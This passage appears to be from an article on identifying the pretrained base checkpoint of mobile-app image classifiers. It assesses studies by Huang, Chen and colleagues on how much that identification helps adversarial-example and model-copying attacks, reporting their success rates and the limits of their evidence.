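| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | MobileNetV2 at width 1.0 | Practically certain |
| Checkpoint | The Keras checkpoint is an ancestor | Practically certain, but there may have been an intermediate model |
| Retrained layers | The last 18 convolutions and the head differ from the checkpoint, and the first 34 match after 8-bit rounding | Practically certain, but not who retrained them |

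The file would look the same if the app's developer had started from someone else's plant classifier, whose last 18 convolutions had already been changed, and then trained only the head.

If the Keras checkpoint had been missing from the list, torchvision would have had a perfect structural match and the highest behavioural score. An investigator who relied on these two tests would have named the wrong base. Comparing the weights would have supported only the conclusion that the model was a MobileNetV2 derived from none of the listed checkpoints.

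### What the right answer is worth to an attacker

In 2021, Huang and colleagues attacked ten app models matched to a public MobileNet. Pictures designed on the identified base succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 7% for pictures designed on a randomly chosen public model. These figures are averages across 11 attack methods, with ten pictures for each app. The identified base did at least as well as the random model in 99% of the 110 combinations of app model and attack method.

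These results suggest that the search found a useful model, but they are weak evidence that it found the exact checkpoint. The random public models may have differed in architecture from the app models, so the advantage could have come mostly from choosing a MobileNet. A fairer test would have compared the identified checkpoint with other checkpoints of the same MobileNet.

The success rates for randomly chosen and identified models also overlap. Attacks using randomly chosen public models fooled the skin-cancer app 31% of the time. Attacks using the identified base model succeeded less than 31% of the time on eight of the ten apps. Each app was tested with ten pictures, so a single picture changes the success rate of one attack method by ten percentage points.

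In 2022, Huang and Chen ran a more informative test on models they had retrained themselves, so they knew each model's true base. Pictures designed using only the base model fooled the retrained models 4% to 34% of the time. The lowest rates came from a flower classifier based on InceptionV3 and from one attack method on a flower classifier based on MobileNetV2. The highest came from a traffic-sign classifier based on MobileNetV2. The success rate can therefore be low even when the base has been correctly identified.

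Some of the variation is probably chance. Huang and Chen report success rates of 14% and 22% for what appears to be the same set-up, a MobileNetV2 flower classifier with a frozen backbone. Each test used 50 pictures, so the two rates represent seven and 11 successes.

Knowing the base is more useful if the attacker also retrains it. Huang and Chen built a substitute from the right base by training it to separate the class they wanted to attack from another class. Attacks using this substitute succeeded between 12% and 72% of the time, and choosing the most easily confused class as the second one raised this to between 20% and 78%. They didn't build similar substitutes from the wrong base, so these tests don't show how much of the improvement depends on identifying the base correctly.

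Chen and colleagues compared right and wrong bases for attackers who want to copy a model. They trained substitutes on the outputs of four classifiers with known bases, starting some from the right base, some from wrong bases and some from scratch. With at least 10,000 queries, substitutes built on the right base were more accurate and agreed more often with the original classifier. This was often true even when the substitute had a different head.

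For real apps, researchers usually can't check whether they found the right base model, because developers rarely disclose it. Huang and colleagues chose their ten app models from matches found by their own search. Researchers can retrain models themselves so that they know the correct base, but their training data and settings may differ from those app developers use. A better test would need developers to disclose the starting checkpoints and conversion settings of models already in their apps.
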